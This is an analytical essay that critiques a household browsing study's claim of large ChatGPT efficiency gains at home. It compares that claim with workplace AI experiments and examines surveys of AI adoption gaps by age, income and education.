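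In Augmented Returns, Schubert considers whether ChatGPT made leisure browsing much more enjoyable and rejects this as the main explanation, because people mostly use ChatGPT alongside productive sites. That is good evidence against ChatGPT directly improving games or streaming. But it can't rule out a change in tastes, a move to phones or a flaw in the instrument, since none of these requires anyone to use ChatGPT for fun.

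### A different yardstick

The method can only measure efficiency at one activity relative to another. Aguiar and colleagues compare computer games with eating, sleeping and personal care, because the technology of sleep hardly changes. When they compare games with all other leisure activities instead, their scaled measure rises from 38% to 60%, which strengthens their main conclusion.

Blank and colleagues use leisure browsing as their yardstick, although it is also the activity with the largest unexplained change. Their appendix says that the formula works with mixed sites too. They don't report the result, but it is easy to calculate from their estimates:

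(0.931 ÷ 1.110) × (−0.285) − 0.011 ≈ −0.250

This corresponds to a scaled efficiency gain of about −22%, so ChatGPT would have made people less efficient at online chores. In the preferred row, their efficiency would have fallen by almost 80%.

That is no more believable than a 32-fold improvement. The estimate for mixed sites is very imprecise, and ChatGPT could replace about 30% of the activities on them, so they are in principle a worse benchmark than leisure sites. But if the model described well how people divide their time, the two benchmarks should produce roughly similar estimates. Instead, one implies that efficiency rose and the other that it fell.

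### Statistical uncertainty

The range of 76% to 176% comes from varying ψ while holding everything else fixed. It isn't a confidence interval, and the paper doesn't report one for the efficiency gain. Aguiar and colleagues do report a standard error for their estimate of 38.3%. They obtained that error, 14.8 points, by repeating the whole procedure on resampled data.

The published t-statistics give a rough interval for the 176% figure, ignoring any error in the elasticities. If the errors in the leisure and productive estimates are independent, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 30% to a gain of about 1,000%. The errors are probably positively correlated, since a household that uses its computer more tends to do more of everything on it. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval would run from roughly zero to more than 600%. Blank and his coauthors could calculate the interval directly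 by resampling households and repeating every step.

The model's efficiency factors are enormous mainly because the leisure estimate is so large. If ChatGPT had doubled efficiency at online chores, leisure browsing should have grown by about 20%, rather than by a factor of 4.5, with η̄ at 0.90, ψ at zero and productive time as estimated. An increase of 20% is within the study's 95% interval for leisure time, so the data don't rule out a doubling, but the scaled efficiency gain would then be about 12%.

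## Whether gains at home exceed gains at work

SIEPR, the Stanford institute that published *AI's big productivity boost?*, wrote that Blank and his coauthors had found "strong evidence" that AI has so far delivered its biggest productivity gains at home. UCLA Anderson Review made a similar claim in the title of its article. Schubert wrote more cautiously, in the title of his Augmented Returns article, that the largest impact "may be happening at home." The study describes its gains as larger than those found at work but of a similar order of magnitude.

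AI could produce a larger percentage gain at home and still save more time at work. Doing a ten-minute task twice as fast saves five minutes, while cutting a 40-hour week by 10% saves four hours. The household study gives only a percentage gain, and it is doubtful that even this is larger than the gain at work.

### The early experiments in one unit

Blank and colleagues compare their result with four workplace studies from 2023, which tested the tools of that time on particular tasks. Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT cut the time people spent on professional writing by 40%. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the output of novice customer-support agents by 34%. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants using GPT-4 finished suitable tasks 25.1% faster, and Peng and colleagues found that programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished 55.8%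 faster.

These figures mix two units. A saving in time can't exceed 100%, but output per hour can rise without limit. If AI cuts the time for a task by a share s, output per hour rises by

1 ÷ (1 − s) − 1.

A 40% cut in time therefore means about 67% more output per hour (1 ÷ 0.6 − 1). The table converts all four results, on the assumption that "faster" means less time.

| Task | Reported result | Less time per task | More output per hour |
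|---|---|---|---|
| Professional writing | 40% less time | 40% | 67% |
| Customer support, novices | 34% more output | 25% | 34% |
| Consulting | 25.1% faster | 25% | 34% |
| Coding | 55.8% faster | 56% | 126% |

The study's introduction puts workplace improvements at about 25% to 56%, which look small beside the home gains of 76% to 176%. Converted to output per hour, the workplace range becomes 34% to 126%, and the coding result falls at the midpoint of the home range, so much of the apparent contrast comes from the units. The comparison is still loose because the home figures are scaled efficiency gains, not increases in output per hour.

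A footnote in the study has a similar problem with units. It describes the leaking-faucet example as "a time savings exceeding 1,000%," but the time falls by just over 90%, and only output per hour could rise by 1,000%.

The early workplace figures probably overstate what a typical worker gained. Output for all the customer-support agents combined, not just the novices, rose by 14%. The coding result came from GitHub's own researchers, who had 95 developers build a simple web server. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), every later study of a broader group found a smaller gain. Lower figures for work would support the universities' claim, but gains at home might also shrink if researchers measured them across many ordinary tasks.

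### Reasons to expect more at home

Blank and colleagues point out that people at home are often beginners. Someone who fills in one tax return a year is less skilled at it than an accountant, and the writing and customer-support studies found the largest gains among weaker or less experienced workers. That is a good reason to expect large gains in speed at home. But beginners are also less likely to notice a wrong answer, and the browsing records wouldn't show when they miss one.

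The authors perhaps give the most weight to how people search at home. Comparing products, adapting a recipe or looking up a symptom can take 15 to 30 minutes on several websites, which a single question to ChatGPT might replace. They estimate gains of 500% to well over 1,000% for such tasks, but these figures are illustrative rather than measured. Office workers also often search across many sites, so this advantage isn't unique to the home.

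The study's other reason is that the estimate describes households especially suited to ChatGPT, which weakens the case that home use is generally more productive than work use. A fair comparison would match these households with the workers who gain most from AI, or typical households with typical workers.

### From faster tasks to hours saved at work

A Microsoft experiment shows how much the choice of workers matters. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. About half, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to email, documents and video meetings. Three of the four authors work for Microsoft, but the study used software records rather than workers' own estimates of the time they saved.

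Before the experiment, workers spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours on average, and using it in at least half the weeks cut it by 3.6 hours, or 31%. Regular users may also have finished documents 5% to 25% faster, but they spent as long in meetings as before. Saving time on email depends on one person's habits, while shortening a meeting requires several people to agree.

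Dillon and colleagues calculate the effect on regular users with the same kind of division as the household study, but it multiplies their original result by only about 2.8 (3.6 ÷ 1.3), compared with about 53 in the household study. Their random assignment also avoids most of the household study's uncertainty about whether exposed households would have changed anyway.

The paper's 2026 revision apparently reports smaller effects on users. According to Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, users cut their email time by about two hours a week, or 17%, in the second half of the trial. The average saving among everyone offered Copilot was about 1.4 hours, close to the earlier figure.

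Neither version matches the 126% gain in the coding experiment, but a smaller percentage gain can save more time. A programmer who becomes 126% more productive at a task that takes an hour a week saves 34 minutes, while a regular Copilot user who spends 31% less time on email saves 3.6 hours.

More recent evidence suggests that a small minority of workers account for most of the hours AI saves at work. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 American adults, including 20,275 workers, in the summer of 2026. More than half of the workers (55%) did not use AI regularly for their jobs. A third used it at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9% who reported saving eight or more hours accounted for over half of the hours saved.

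Respondents estimated their own time savings. They came from an online panel rather than a random sample, although the researchers weighted them to match the population. If enthusiasts exaggerate their savings, the survey will overstate both the total and the top 9%'s share. The general pattern is still plausible, since 74% of information and technology workers reported saving at least an hour, compared with 20% in hospitality and services.

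Even people with the same duties often differ in whether they use AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked American workers which of their regular tasks they used it for. For most tasks, fewer than half of the workers who did the task used AI for it. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, also found broad but uneven use across kinds of work. AI can therefore produce a large gain on a task in an experiment while hardly changing the average working week.

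### What workers do with the time

Saving time on a task doesn't necessarily shorten the workday or increase output. In the Korean survey by Suh and Oh, AI cut working time by 3.8%, about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The correlation between workers' time savings and changes in their output was close to zero, because they mostly spent the saved time on leisure at work. In a UK government trial of Copilot, staff saved 1.3 hours on a drafting task and 0.7 hours on meeting notes, but the evaluation found no evidence of higher productivity, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*.

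Elsewhere, the saved time has gone into more work. Laura Counts of UC Berkeley's business school describes an eight-month study of a 200-person technology company, where employees using AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day. In the Northeastern survey, 66% of workers at places where almost everyone used AI said their employer had expected more of them since the tools arrived, compared with 25% at places where only a few people used AI.

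In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) look for such a change across the American workforce. They combine time diaries from 2004 to 2023 with a measure of each occupation's exposure to AI, based on how closely its tasks match AI patents. After ChatGPT's release, workers in occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure added 3.75 hours of work a week relative to those at the 25th. Leisure fell, especially socializing, relaxing and travel.

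Almost four hours is a lot to attribute to ChatGPT. The diaries cover only its first 13 months, and a survey cited by Dillon and colleagues found that even by August 2024 only about a quarter of American workers had used generative AI at work. Jiang and colleagues observe people's occupations but not their AI use, so other changes affecting office jobs in 2023 could explain some of those hours. Dillon and colleagues also cite Danish research that found no measurable effect of chatbots on working hours. Ahn and Carollo (2026) find that AI's positive effect on hours weakened markedly after large language models arrived.

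If Jiang and colleagues are right, however, people in exposed jobs shifted what leisure they had toward screens. In the household study, homes with high browsing exposure may well include more people with such jobs, and someone who comes home tired from a longer day may choose a streaming site over dinner with friends. Online leisure would then rise without chores becoming more efficient. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't connect home use with exposure at work.

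### Time saved at home

Few studies have directly measured the time AI saves at home. The best is probably the Chinese homework study by Strömberg and colleagues, in which the time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. At that rate, pupils could finish 42% more assignments per hour, which is well within the range of gains measured at work. The pupils' lower exam scores make it doubtful that the whole gain was real.

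Google has much broader data on home use, but none on time saved. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) classified about 15 million interactions with Google's AI tools from two weeks in April 2026. More than 86% of the conversations were unrelated to work. This doesn't show that 86% of the benefit comes from home use, because some of those conversations were for fun, and the data leave out Google's office software and paid business use of its models.

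The same report estimates that AI could be worth about $100 billion a year to American households in unpaid work, assuming it saves an average of 30 minutes a week. If it saved only ten minutes, the value would be about $33 billion. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that a finished conversation doesn't prove that the person saved time or achieved anything.

PwC's *The $330 billion opportunity* (2026) gives a larger estimate, of up to $330 billion a year. PwC produced the report with Meta, which has a commercial interest in household AI. The report models a reduction of 18% to 42% in the time people spend on household activities that AI supports, which would raise output per hour by 22% to 72%. Even the top of that range is slightly below the household study's lowest headline figure.

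The time saved also depends on how much of home life AI can take over. *LifeVal* (2026), a test of AI models on personal tasks, starts from surveys of how people spend their time. It notes that some of the most time-consuming activities leave limited room for AI, which can advise people on sleeping and eating but can't do either for them. Paid work can also be largely physical, but many office jobs involve hours of reading and writing every day. The average household probably spends far fewer hours on such tasks, so it would need a much larger percentage gain to save as much time.

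A hypothetical household that spends three hours a week on online chores would save an hour and a half if ChatGPT doubled its efficiency and it did no more chores than before. That is close to the 1.3 hours of email time that the average worker saved when offered Copilot, even though the household's output per hour would rise by 100% and the worker's by only about 12%.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP leaves out unpaid work, so it falls when a household starts doing something it used to pay for. Suppose a family used to pay an accountant $250 to prepare its tax return and now spends two hours preparing it with a free chatbot. The family still gets its tax return, but measured output falls by $250. Productivity figures also leave out the family's two hours, so they can't show whether AI made the work quicker.

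Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026), in *AI, household time, and productivity*, warn that such shifts can even make productivity appear to fall when an innovation is useful. They add that the potential for substitution has grown. Eight types of paid service that households can often provide for themselves, including child care and food services, rose from about 11% of US non-farm employment in 1990 to 15.7% in 2025.

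Home technology can also raise measured output. Washing machines and refrigerators saved time in the home, which helped more women take paid jobs. According to Coyle and colleagues, this raised measured productivity growth in the 1970s and 1980s. If AI saves people time on household administration, some of them may use it for paid work. GDP would then include part of the gain, but the figures would not identify AI use at home as the source.

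Coyle and colleagues therefore want economists to measure productivity in both paid and unpaid work, and to track how activities move between the two and how people jointly allocate their time and money. For timely evidence, they suggest comparing Google's ATLAS data with the American Time Use Survey. Such a comparison already shows that people use Gemini, Google's chatbot, disproportionately for education, household management and dealing with banks or public services, and less for cooking and housework.

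Codreanu is an ATLAS author, and Coyle and Turrell contributed to the project, so their enthusiasm for the data isn't surprising. ATLAS can show sooner than an annual survey what people ask about. But a large share of conversations about government forms could mean either that AI saves a lot of time on them or that people need many attempts to get a useful answer. Measuring productivity at home would also require records of how long each task took and whether the person completed it properly.

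Free access creates a further gap in the statistics. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, report that about 15.5 million of OpenAI's estimated 400 million weekly users subscribed to its standard paid service in May 2025. More than 95% of users therefore paid nothing, and household consumption statistics don't explicitly record the service they received. Coyle and Poquiz describe several ways to value it, such as using the price of the paid version, adding up the cost of providing it, or asking people to choose between it and a sum of money.

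### The price of giving up AI

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimate consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In March 2026, they asked American users of generative AI whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each offer gives a demand curve, and the area under it gives the average value.

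The average user would need $124.50 to go without AI for a month, up from $98 in July 2025. Multiplying by 115 million users and 12 months gives a total of $172 billion a year, compared with $116 billion in 2025. Consumers worldwide spent an estimated $14.2 billion on generative AI in 2025. Most of the benefit therefore seems to go to users rather than the companies, as one would expect when so many people use the free versions.

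Half of users would have given up AI for about $11.40, much less than the average valuation. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* interprets the large gap between the median and the average as a sign that a small number of users get outsized value. About 12% refused even the highest offer of $500. Valued at $500 each, they account for $60 of the average, or nearly half.

The authors consider the cap conservative, since some of these people might have wanted more than $500. But nobody had to give up AI, and people may refuse money in a survey that they would accept in reality. If some of the 12% clicked "no" without thinking about the amount, the total would be too high. The authors acknowledge this kind of bias but argue that it should affect both years and so matter less for the growth between them.

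The consumer surplus estimates don't show whether AI is more valuable at home than at work, because the survey question covered all uses together. The 49% of respondents who used AI for work had a median valuation about $9 higher than that of otherwise similar users who didn't. The valuations also include benefits other than time saved, such as entertainment, better answers and the pleasure of using the tools.

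Even so, the median valuation of $11.40 a month is a rough check on the largest claims about home efficiency. If people valued their time at $15 an hour, it would correspond to about 46 minutes a month. Saving an hour and a half of chores every week would add up to more than six hours a month, worth almost $100, so the typical user is unlikely to have saved that much. The average of $124.50 would correspond to more than eight hours a month, but it reflects the valuations of a minority, and some of those hours may be at work.

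## The gap in home use by age and income

Adoption in the browsing study rose from 9.3% to 16.3% of households during 2024. It was much higher among young and high-income households throughout the year, and Blank and colleagues describe a "generative AI divide" that grew over that period. Their records end in 2024, so evidence of any later change has to come from surveys and payment data.

### Adoption in the browsing records

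| Households that had ever used ChatGPT | End of 2023 | Mid-2024 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.3% | 11.9% | 16.3% |
| Low income | 7.1% | 8.8% | 13.3% |
| Middle income | 8.1% | 10.4% | 14.3% |
| High income | 12.0% | 15.3% | 20.3% |
| Young | 14.1% | 18.0% | 24.1% |
| Middle-aged | 11.3% | 14.5% | 21.0% |
| Old | 6.3% | 7.9% | 10.6% |

In the young group, the head of the household is 34 or younger, according to Stanford University's *Younger, wealthier households are pulling ahead on AI’s benefits*. The article compares this group's rate of 24% with 11% for "older households," which here means only the old group, not everyone over 34.

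The other group cutoffs can be estimated from the averages. With income brackets weighted as in the census survey, the rates for the three income groups average to the overall rate only if low income means under $40,000 and high income means over $100,000. The same calculation suggests that the old group starts at about age 50.

Some of the lowest income brackets had higher adoption rates than the brackets above them, probably because many students and recent graduates have low incomes but adopt new software early. The low-income average therefore combines very different people, such as a 20-year-old student and a 70-year-old with a small pension.

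Adoption in low-income and middle-income households differed by only one percentage point on each of the two year-end dates, so the income divide was mainly between households with incomes above $100,000 and everyone else. Middle-aged households nearly doubled their adoption during 2024, finishing the year three percentage points behind young households and more than ten ahead of old ones.

### Whether the gap widened in 2024

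The answer depends on how one measures the gap. The next table, calculated from the rates above, compares high-income households with low-income ones and young households with old ones.

| | End of 2023 | Mid-2024 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income gap, percentage points | 4.9 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Income gap, ratio | 1.69 | 1.74 | 1.53 |
| Age gap, percentage points | 7.8 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Age gap, ratio | 2.24 | 2.28 | 2.27 |

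The age and income gaps both widened in percentage points. But the income gap narrowed as a ratio, because low-income adoption grew by 87% during the year and high-income adoption by 69%. The age ratio hardly changed.

Points and ratios can disagree like this because new products tend to spread along an S-shaped curve. Adoption is slow at first, then speeds up, and slows again when few non-users are left. Suppose two groups follow the same curve, but group B is always one year behind group A.

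| Year | Group A | Group B | Gap, points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 11% | 9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 13 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 50% | 33% | 17 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 67% | 50% | 17 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 80% | 67% | 13 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 89% | 80% | 9 | 1.1 |

Group B's delay stays the same, but the gap in points nearly doubles before it shrinks, and the ratio falls every year. One would expect the gap in points to grow in a product's early years even if the slower group isn't falling further behind.

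The income figures resemble the first years of this example. High-income households were at 12.0% at the end of 2023, and low-income households passed that level about ten months later. Old households were further behind, and at the end of 2024 they still hadn't reached the 14.1% young households were at a year earlier.

Odds are a better test at this stage. The odds are the number of adopters for each non-adopter, and in the example group A's odds are always twice group B's. The odds of adoption in high-income households were 1.78 times those in low-income households at the end of 2023 and 1.66 times at the end of 2024. The ratio for young versus old households rose from 2.44 to 2.68. By this measure, the income gap narrowed slightly while the age gap widened slightly, so the claim of a widening divide is better supported for age than for income.

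The gap in percentage points still matters because it measures how many more low-income households miss out. Per 100 households, the low-income group had five fewer adopters than the high-income group in 2023 and seven fewer in 2024.

We can't tell from the curve whether the slower group will eventually catch up. If half of older Americans never want a chatbot, the age gap will stay large, but the first two years of the curve would look much the same as if they were only slow to adopt.

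### What phones could have hidden

The records miss people who use ChatGPT only on a phone, which could distort the gaps in either direction. Suppose 30% of households in both income groups use ChatGPT, but two-thirds of the high-income users open it on the tracked computer and only half of the low-income users do. The records would show adoption rates of 20% and 15%, although the true rates are equal. This is a realistic concern because low-income households are probably more likely to rely on phones.

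The browsing records probably understate the age gap, because many people in their twenties may use only the phone app. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), supports this with survey figures that cover use on any device. In Pew's 2024 survey, 43% of adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 17% of those aged 50 to 64 and 6% of those 65 and over. Adults under 30 were roughly three and a half times as likely to have used it as those aged 50 and over. In the browsing records for mid-2024, young households were only 2.3 times as likely as old ones to have used it.

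Phones may not explain the whole difference, because the age limits aren't identical and some of the use recorded for older households is probably by teenagers.

The records could also exaggerate the growth of the income gap if people who took up ChatGPT in 2024 were more likely than earlier users to start on a phone, especially in low-income households.

### The age gap since 2024

Home use has grown since the browsing records ended. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*, track it with the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of adults aged 18 to 64. The share who used generative AI outside work rose from 36.0% in the third quarter of 2024 to 54.8% in the second quarter of 2026.

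The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, reports a higher figure. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in November, finds that three in four adults have used generative AI. The press release, *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026), puts the figure two years earlier at 45%. The association has an interest in showing that AI is popular, and its figure includes work use and people who tried a tool only once.

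These totals suggest that the country has reached the middle of the adoption curve, though they don't show who the users are. If the slower groups are merely late, the percentage-point gap between them and the faster groups should now be near its peak or starting to shrink.

Pew's figures for ChatGPT fit that pattern. The last three columns compare the youngest group with the oldest and are calculated from Pew's percentages.

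| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Gap, points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% | 29 | 8.3 | 12 |
| 2024 | 43% | 27% | 17% | 6% | 37 | 7.2 | 12 |
| 2025 | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% | 48 | 5.8 | 12 |
| 2026 | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% | 42 | 3.2 | 7 |

Until 2025, the percentage-point gap grew while the odds ratio stayed at about 12. This is the pattern we would expect if older people were following the same adoption curve as younger people, with a constant delay. In 2026 the gap narrowed on all three measures. Use among people 65 and over nearly doubled in a year, while use among those under 30 hardly rose.

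Some of the narrowing may come from a change in the question. Until 2025, Pew Research Center asked whether people had ever used ChatGPT, and in 2026 it asked whether they ever use it. Someone who had tried it once and given up could say yes to the first and no to the second. A six-point change in the gap between two such surveys could also be chance, since the 2026 margins of error are 4.3 points for the youngest group and 3.0 for the oldest.

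Pew asked more broadly about chatbots of any kind and found that the gap between adults under 30 and those 65 and over stayed at 43 points between summer 2024 and February 2026. Use rose by 11 points in both groups, from 55% to 66% among the younger adults and from 12% to 23% among the older ones. People aged 30 to 49 rose from 41% to 61% and have almost caught up with the youngest group. Those aged 50 to 64 also gained some ground, rising from 25% to 42%.

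Some of this use is for work. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, measures personal use separately, though its surveys are much smaller. Between April and November 2025, the share of people who used AI in their personal lives rose from 54% to 73% among those aged 18 to 29 and from 36% to 50% among those 60 and over. The gap between these two groups grew from 18 points to 23, although NORC describes the age gap as narrowing. It narrowed only between older people and those aged 30 to 44, whose use rose and then fell back. Each survey had between 1,090 and 1,245 respondents, so the figures for a single age group could easily be off by several points.

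The age gap has probably narrowed for people in their thirties, forties and fifties. For those over 65, the ratio of younger people's use to theirs has fallen a lot, but the evidence is mixed on whether the gap in percentage points has narrowed. In Pew's 2026 survey, about seven in ten people who didn't use chatbots said they were unlikely to use one in the next 12 months.

People can now also use AI at home without a chatbot. Pew Research Center found that 38% of people 65 and over read the AI summaries at the top of search results, compared with 72% of those under 30. The older group was about half as likely as the younger group to read these summaries, but only about a third as likely to use a chatbot.

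### The income and education gaps since 2024

The browsing study's lack of phone data can't fully explain its income gap, because surveys that include phone use also show large gaps. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 41% of lower-income adults used chatbots, compared with 49% of middle-income and 66% of upper-income adults.

The Census Bureau asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months, which is closer to what the browsing study measured. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), the share was 40.2% in households with incomes under $25,000 and 76.7% in those with incomes of $150,000 or more. The answers date from June 2025, but the U.S. Census Bureau (2026) released them in April 2026. The sample included about 30,000 households, so chance can't explain a difference that large. But the question includes use for work,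 which probably widens the income gap, and a larger household is more likely to include someone who has used AI.

The evidence on whether the income gap has narrowed is less clear. Pew found that upper-income adults were 1.6 times as likely as lower-income adults to use a chatbot, close to the ratio of 1.5 in the browsing records for late 2024. The odds ratio is larger in Pew's data, at 2.8 compared with 1.7. But because Pew counts individuals, includes all devices and chatbots, and divides incomes differently, this difference doesn't establish that the gap has widened. The comparison also gives no sign that the gap is narrowing.

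*Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026), a November RAND report with the most recent survey evidence, also points to a continuing gap. It draws on surveys of about 1,000 parents and 1,800 young people aged 12 to 18. AI use is rising fast in both groups, but higher-income parents use AI more than lower-income parents and encourage their teenagers to use it more. RAND warns that this could contribute to an income gap in teenagers' use of AI for schoolwork.

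The gap by education seems to have widened during 2025. In NORC's surveys, personal use among people with a bachelor's degree rose from 59% in April to 78% in November. Among those with a high school education or less, it rose from 39% to 50%, all of it before the end of August. The gap grew from 20 points to 28, and the odds ratio from 2.3 to 3.5. This change is larger than the one in NORC's age figures, but the samples are small enough to warrant some caution.

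The Census data show a similar divide. Among people who hadn't completed high school, 29.6% lived in a household where someone had used AI, compared with 46.1% of those with a high school diploma and 55.8% of those with some college education. The AI questions added to the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* are about the workplace, so the report doesn't offer another check on home use.

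The size of the income gap also depends on the chatbot. The research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked about 5,000 adults in March and April 2026 which AI services they had used in the past week. The table compares each service's users with the adult population.

| | Household income under $50,000 | $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 24% | 50% |
| Meta AI users | 32% | 37% |
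| Gemini users | 20% | 56% |
| ChatGPT users | 17% | 60% |
| Microsoft Copilot users | 15% | 64% |
| Claude users | 6% | 80% |

These shares imply that adults in the higher income group were about 1.7 times as likely as those in the lower one to use ChatGPT in a given week. The ratio for Claude is about six, although only 201 respondents had used it. Lower-income adults, however, were almost twice as likely as higher-income adults to use Meta AI.

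A browsing study that tracked only ChatGPT in 2026 would therefore miss users who tend to have lower incomes, and would overstate the income gap in overall AI use. This was probably a smaller problem in 2024, because Blank and colleagues report that most of their panelists who used other chatbots had tried ChatGPT first.

### How often people use AI

As more people try a chatbot at least once, having tried one becomes a weaker indicator of who benefits. In the CCIA's November 2026 survey, 75% of adults had used generative AI, but only 30% used it every day. The browsing study has the same weakness because its measure is a single visit. According to Stanford's article, younger and wealthier households were also more likely to keep using ChatGPT after they started.

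Pew's 2026 figures show how much wider the age gap is for daily use. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Age | Ever use a chatbot | Use one daily | Daily users as a share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 47% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 56% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 45% |
| 65+ | 23% | 7% | 30% |

People under 30 are about three times as likely as those 65 and over to use a chatbot at all, and more than four times as likely to use one every day. People aged 50 to 64 are less likely than those under 30 to use chatbots, but those who do are about as likely to use them daily, so most of the gap between these two groups is in whether people use a chatbot at all.

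Use at work could account for some of the age difference in daily use, since many people over 65 have retired. Searching for information is closer to what people do at home, and 54% of adults under 30 use chatbots for it, compared with 20% of those 65 and over. This gap is similar to the age gap in using chatbots at all.

Surveys of weekly use, including Epoch AI's figures for ChatGPT, suggest that the income gap appears in regular use as well as in who has ever tried a chatbot. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) introduces a monthly survey, started in October, that asks about personal use separately from use for paid work. It should eventually make it easier to track changes in how often people use AI.

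### Who pays for AI

Few households pay for AI, and those that do tend to have high incomes. Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) estimates that about 3% of the bank's customer households paid for AI services in early 2026, with a median payment of $20 in February. The share was highest among households earning more than $125,000. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports PNC Bank data showing that about 2% of households nationally pay for AI, many of them with upper incomes.

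According to Consumer Edge, a company that sells analysis of card spending, about 5% of cardholders with incomes of $150,000 or more paid for at least one AI service in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 2.4% in the lowest income group. Measured in percentage points, the gap had grown from 1.4 to 2.6 in a year.

The company's figures imply that payment rates a year earlier were about 2.5% in the top group and 1.1% in the bottom one, so the ratio fell from about 2.3 to 2.1. Paid AI is at the very start of its adoption, when the gap in percentage points can grow even as the ratio shrinks. Bank of America's data also suggest that middle-income households may be catching up somewhat. In February 2026, median AI spending grew more than twice as fast among paying households with incomes of $75,000 to $125,000 as among those with higher incomes. However, this measures only how much paying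 households spend, so it doesn't show that more middle-income households have started to pay.

Paid use varies with age much as free use does. Bank of America finds that Generation Z and younger millennial households (born in 1989 or later) are more likely to pay than those born between 1965 and 1988. Consumer Edge also finds the highest rates among people under 35, and slower growth among those over 55 than among younger adults.

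Payment records leave out subscriptions that employers provide. Counting these would probably widen the income gap, since people in well-paid office jobs are more likely to have them. The records can also put a user in the wrong age group. If a father pays for his daughter's ChatGPT account while she is at college, the records show a middle-aged subscriber.

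## Whether wider access would spread the gains

Lower-income households could benefit less from ChatGPT because fewer of them use it, or because those who do gain less. Free access might raise adoption, but it wouldn't help people who gain little from using it. Surveys and browsing records both show the gap in adoption, but there is much less evidence on how much each user gains.

### Effects by income and age

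In an appendix, Blank and colleagues repeat their main estimates for each income group and each age group. The table gives the results, with intervals derived from the t-statistics as before.

| Households | Leisure time, logs | Equivalent to | Implied 95% interval | Leisure share, points | Productive share, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | +4.530 | 93 times | 7 to 1,200 times | +40.7 | −35.5 |
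| Middle income | +0.716 | 2.0 times | 0.2 to 18 times | +25.7 | −22.7 |
| High income | +0.614 | 1.8 times | 0.2 to 22 times | +29.6 | −12.8 |
| Young | +2.375 | 11 times | 0.3 to 420 times | +36.6 | −51.4 |
| Middle-aged | +1.238 | 3.4 times | 0.6 to 19 times | +33.4 | −30.5 |
| Old | +1.351 | 3.9 times | 0.2 to 68 times | +20.6 | +19.0 |

The low-income estimate is far too large to take literally. It implies that someone who spent ten minutes a day on leisure sites before adopting ChatGPT would spend more than 15 hours a day on them afterward. For high-income households, the estimate implies that leisure time nearly doubles, but it isn't statistically different from zero. The difference between the two groups only just passes the usual test of significance (t ≈ 2.2). With six groups and seven outcomes to compare, a few differences of that size could easily appear by chance.

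Unrecorded adoption may also inflate the low-income estimate more than the others. If low-income households often use ChatGPT on a phone, and the records caught only half of the adoption that exposure caused, the true estimate would be 2.265 in logs, a factor of about 10 instead of 93. Students finishing their courses could also distort the low-income estimate more than the others, since many students have low incomes.

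The estimated changes in leisure share are more precise. The share rises by 26 to 41 points in the three income groups, and the differences between them are well within the margin of error. Low-income adopters therefore show no sign of responding less than others, but leisure share only measures how they divide their time online, not how much they gain.

The estimates of leisure time are too imprecise to rank the age groups. The instrument is weak for young households, with an F-statistic of 11, barely above the usual threshold of 10. Old households don't fit the study's main finding. Their productive share rose by 19 points, while that of middle-aged households fell by 31, and chance would rarely produce so large a difference (t ≈ 2.7). But the rise among old households isn't significant on its own. The only significant change in their shares was a 40-point fall for mixed sites such as YouTube.

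Blank and colleagues don't report efficiency gains by group, but we can calculate them from their formula if we assume that the rainfall elasticities are the same for everyone and that leisure efficiency doesn't improve. The scaled efficiency gain is then about 790% for low-income households, 96% for middle-income ones and 99% for high-income ones. By age, it is about 2,350% for the young, 297% for the middle-aged and −75% for the old. These figures are not credible measures of who benefits, but they show how unstable the headline calculation is. The calculation also provides no evidence that older households, a main target of proposals to widen access, became faster at online chores.

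### Experiments on education gaps

Experiments give a clearer picture because they measure the quality of people's work as well as the time it takes. Most compare workers within one firm or occupation, where education varies little. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues instead compared people with different levels of education in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, first released in February 2026 and expanded in May.

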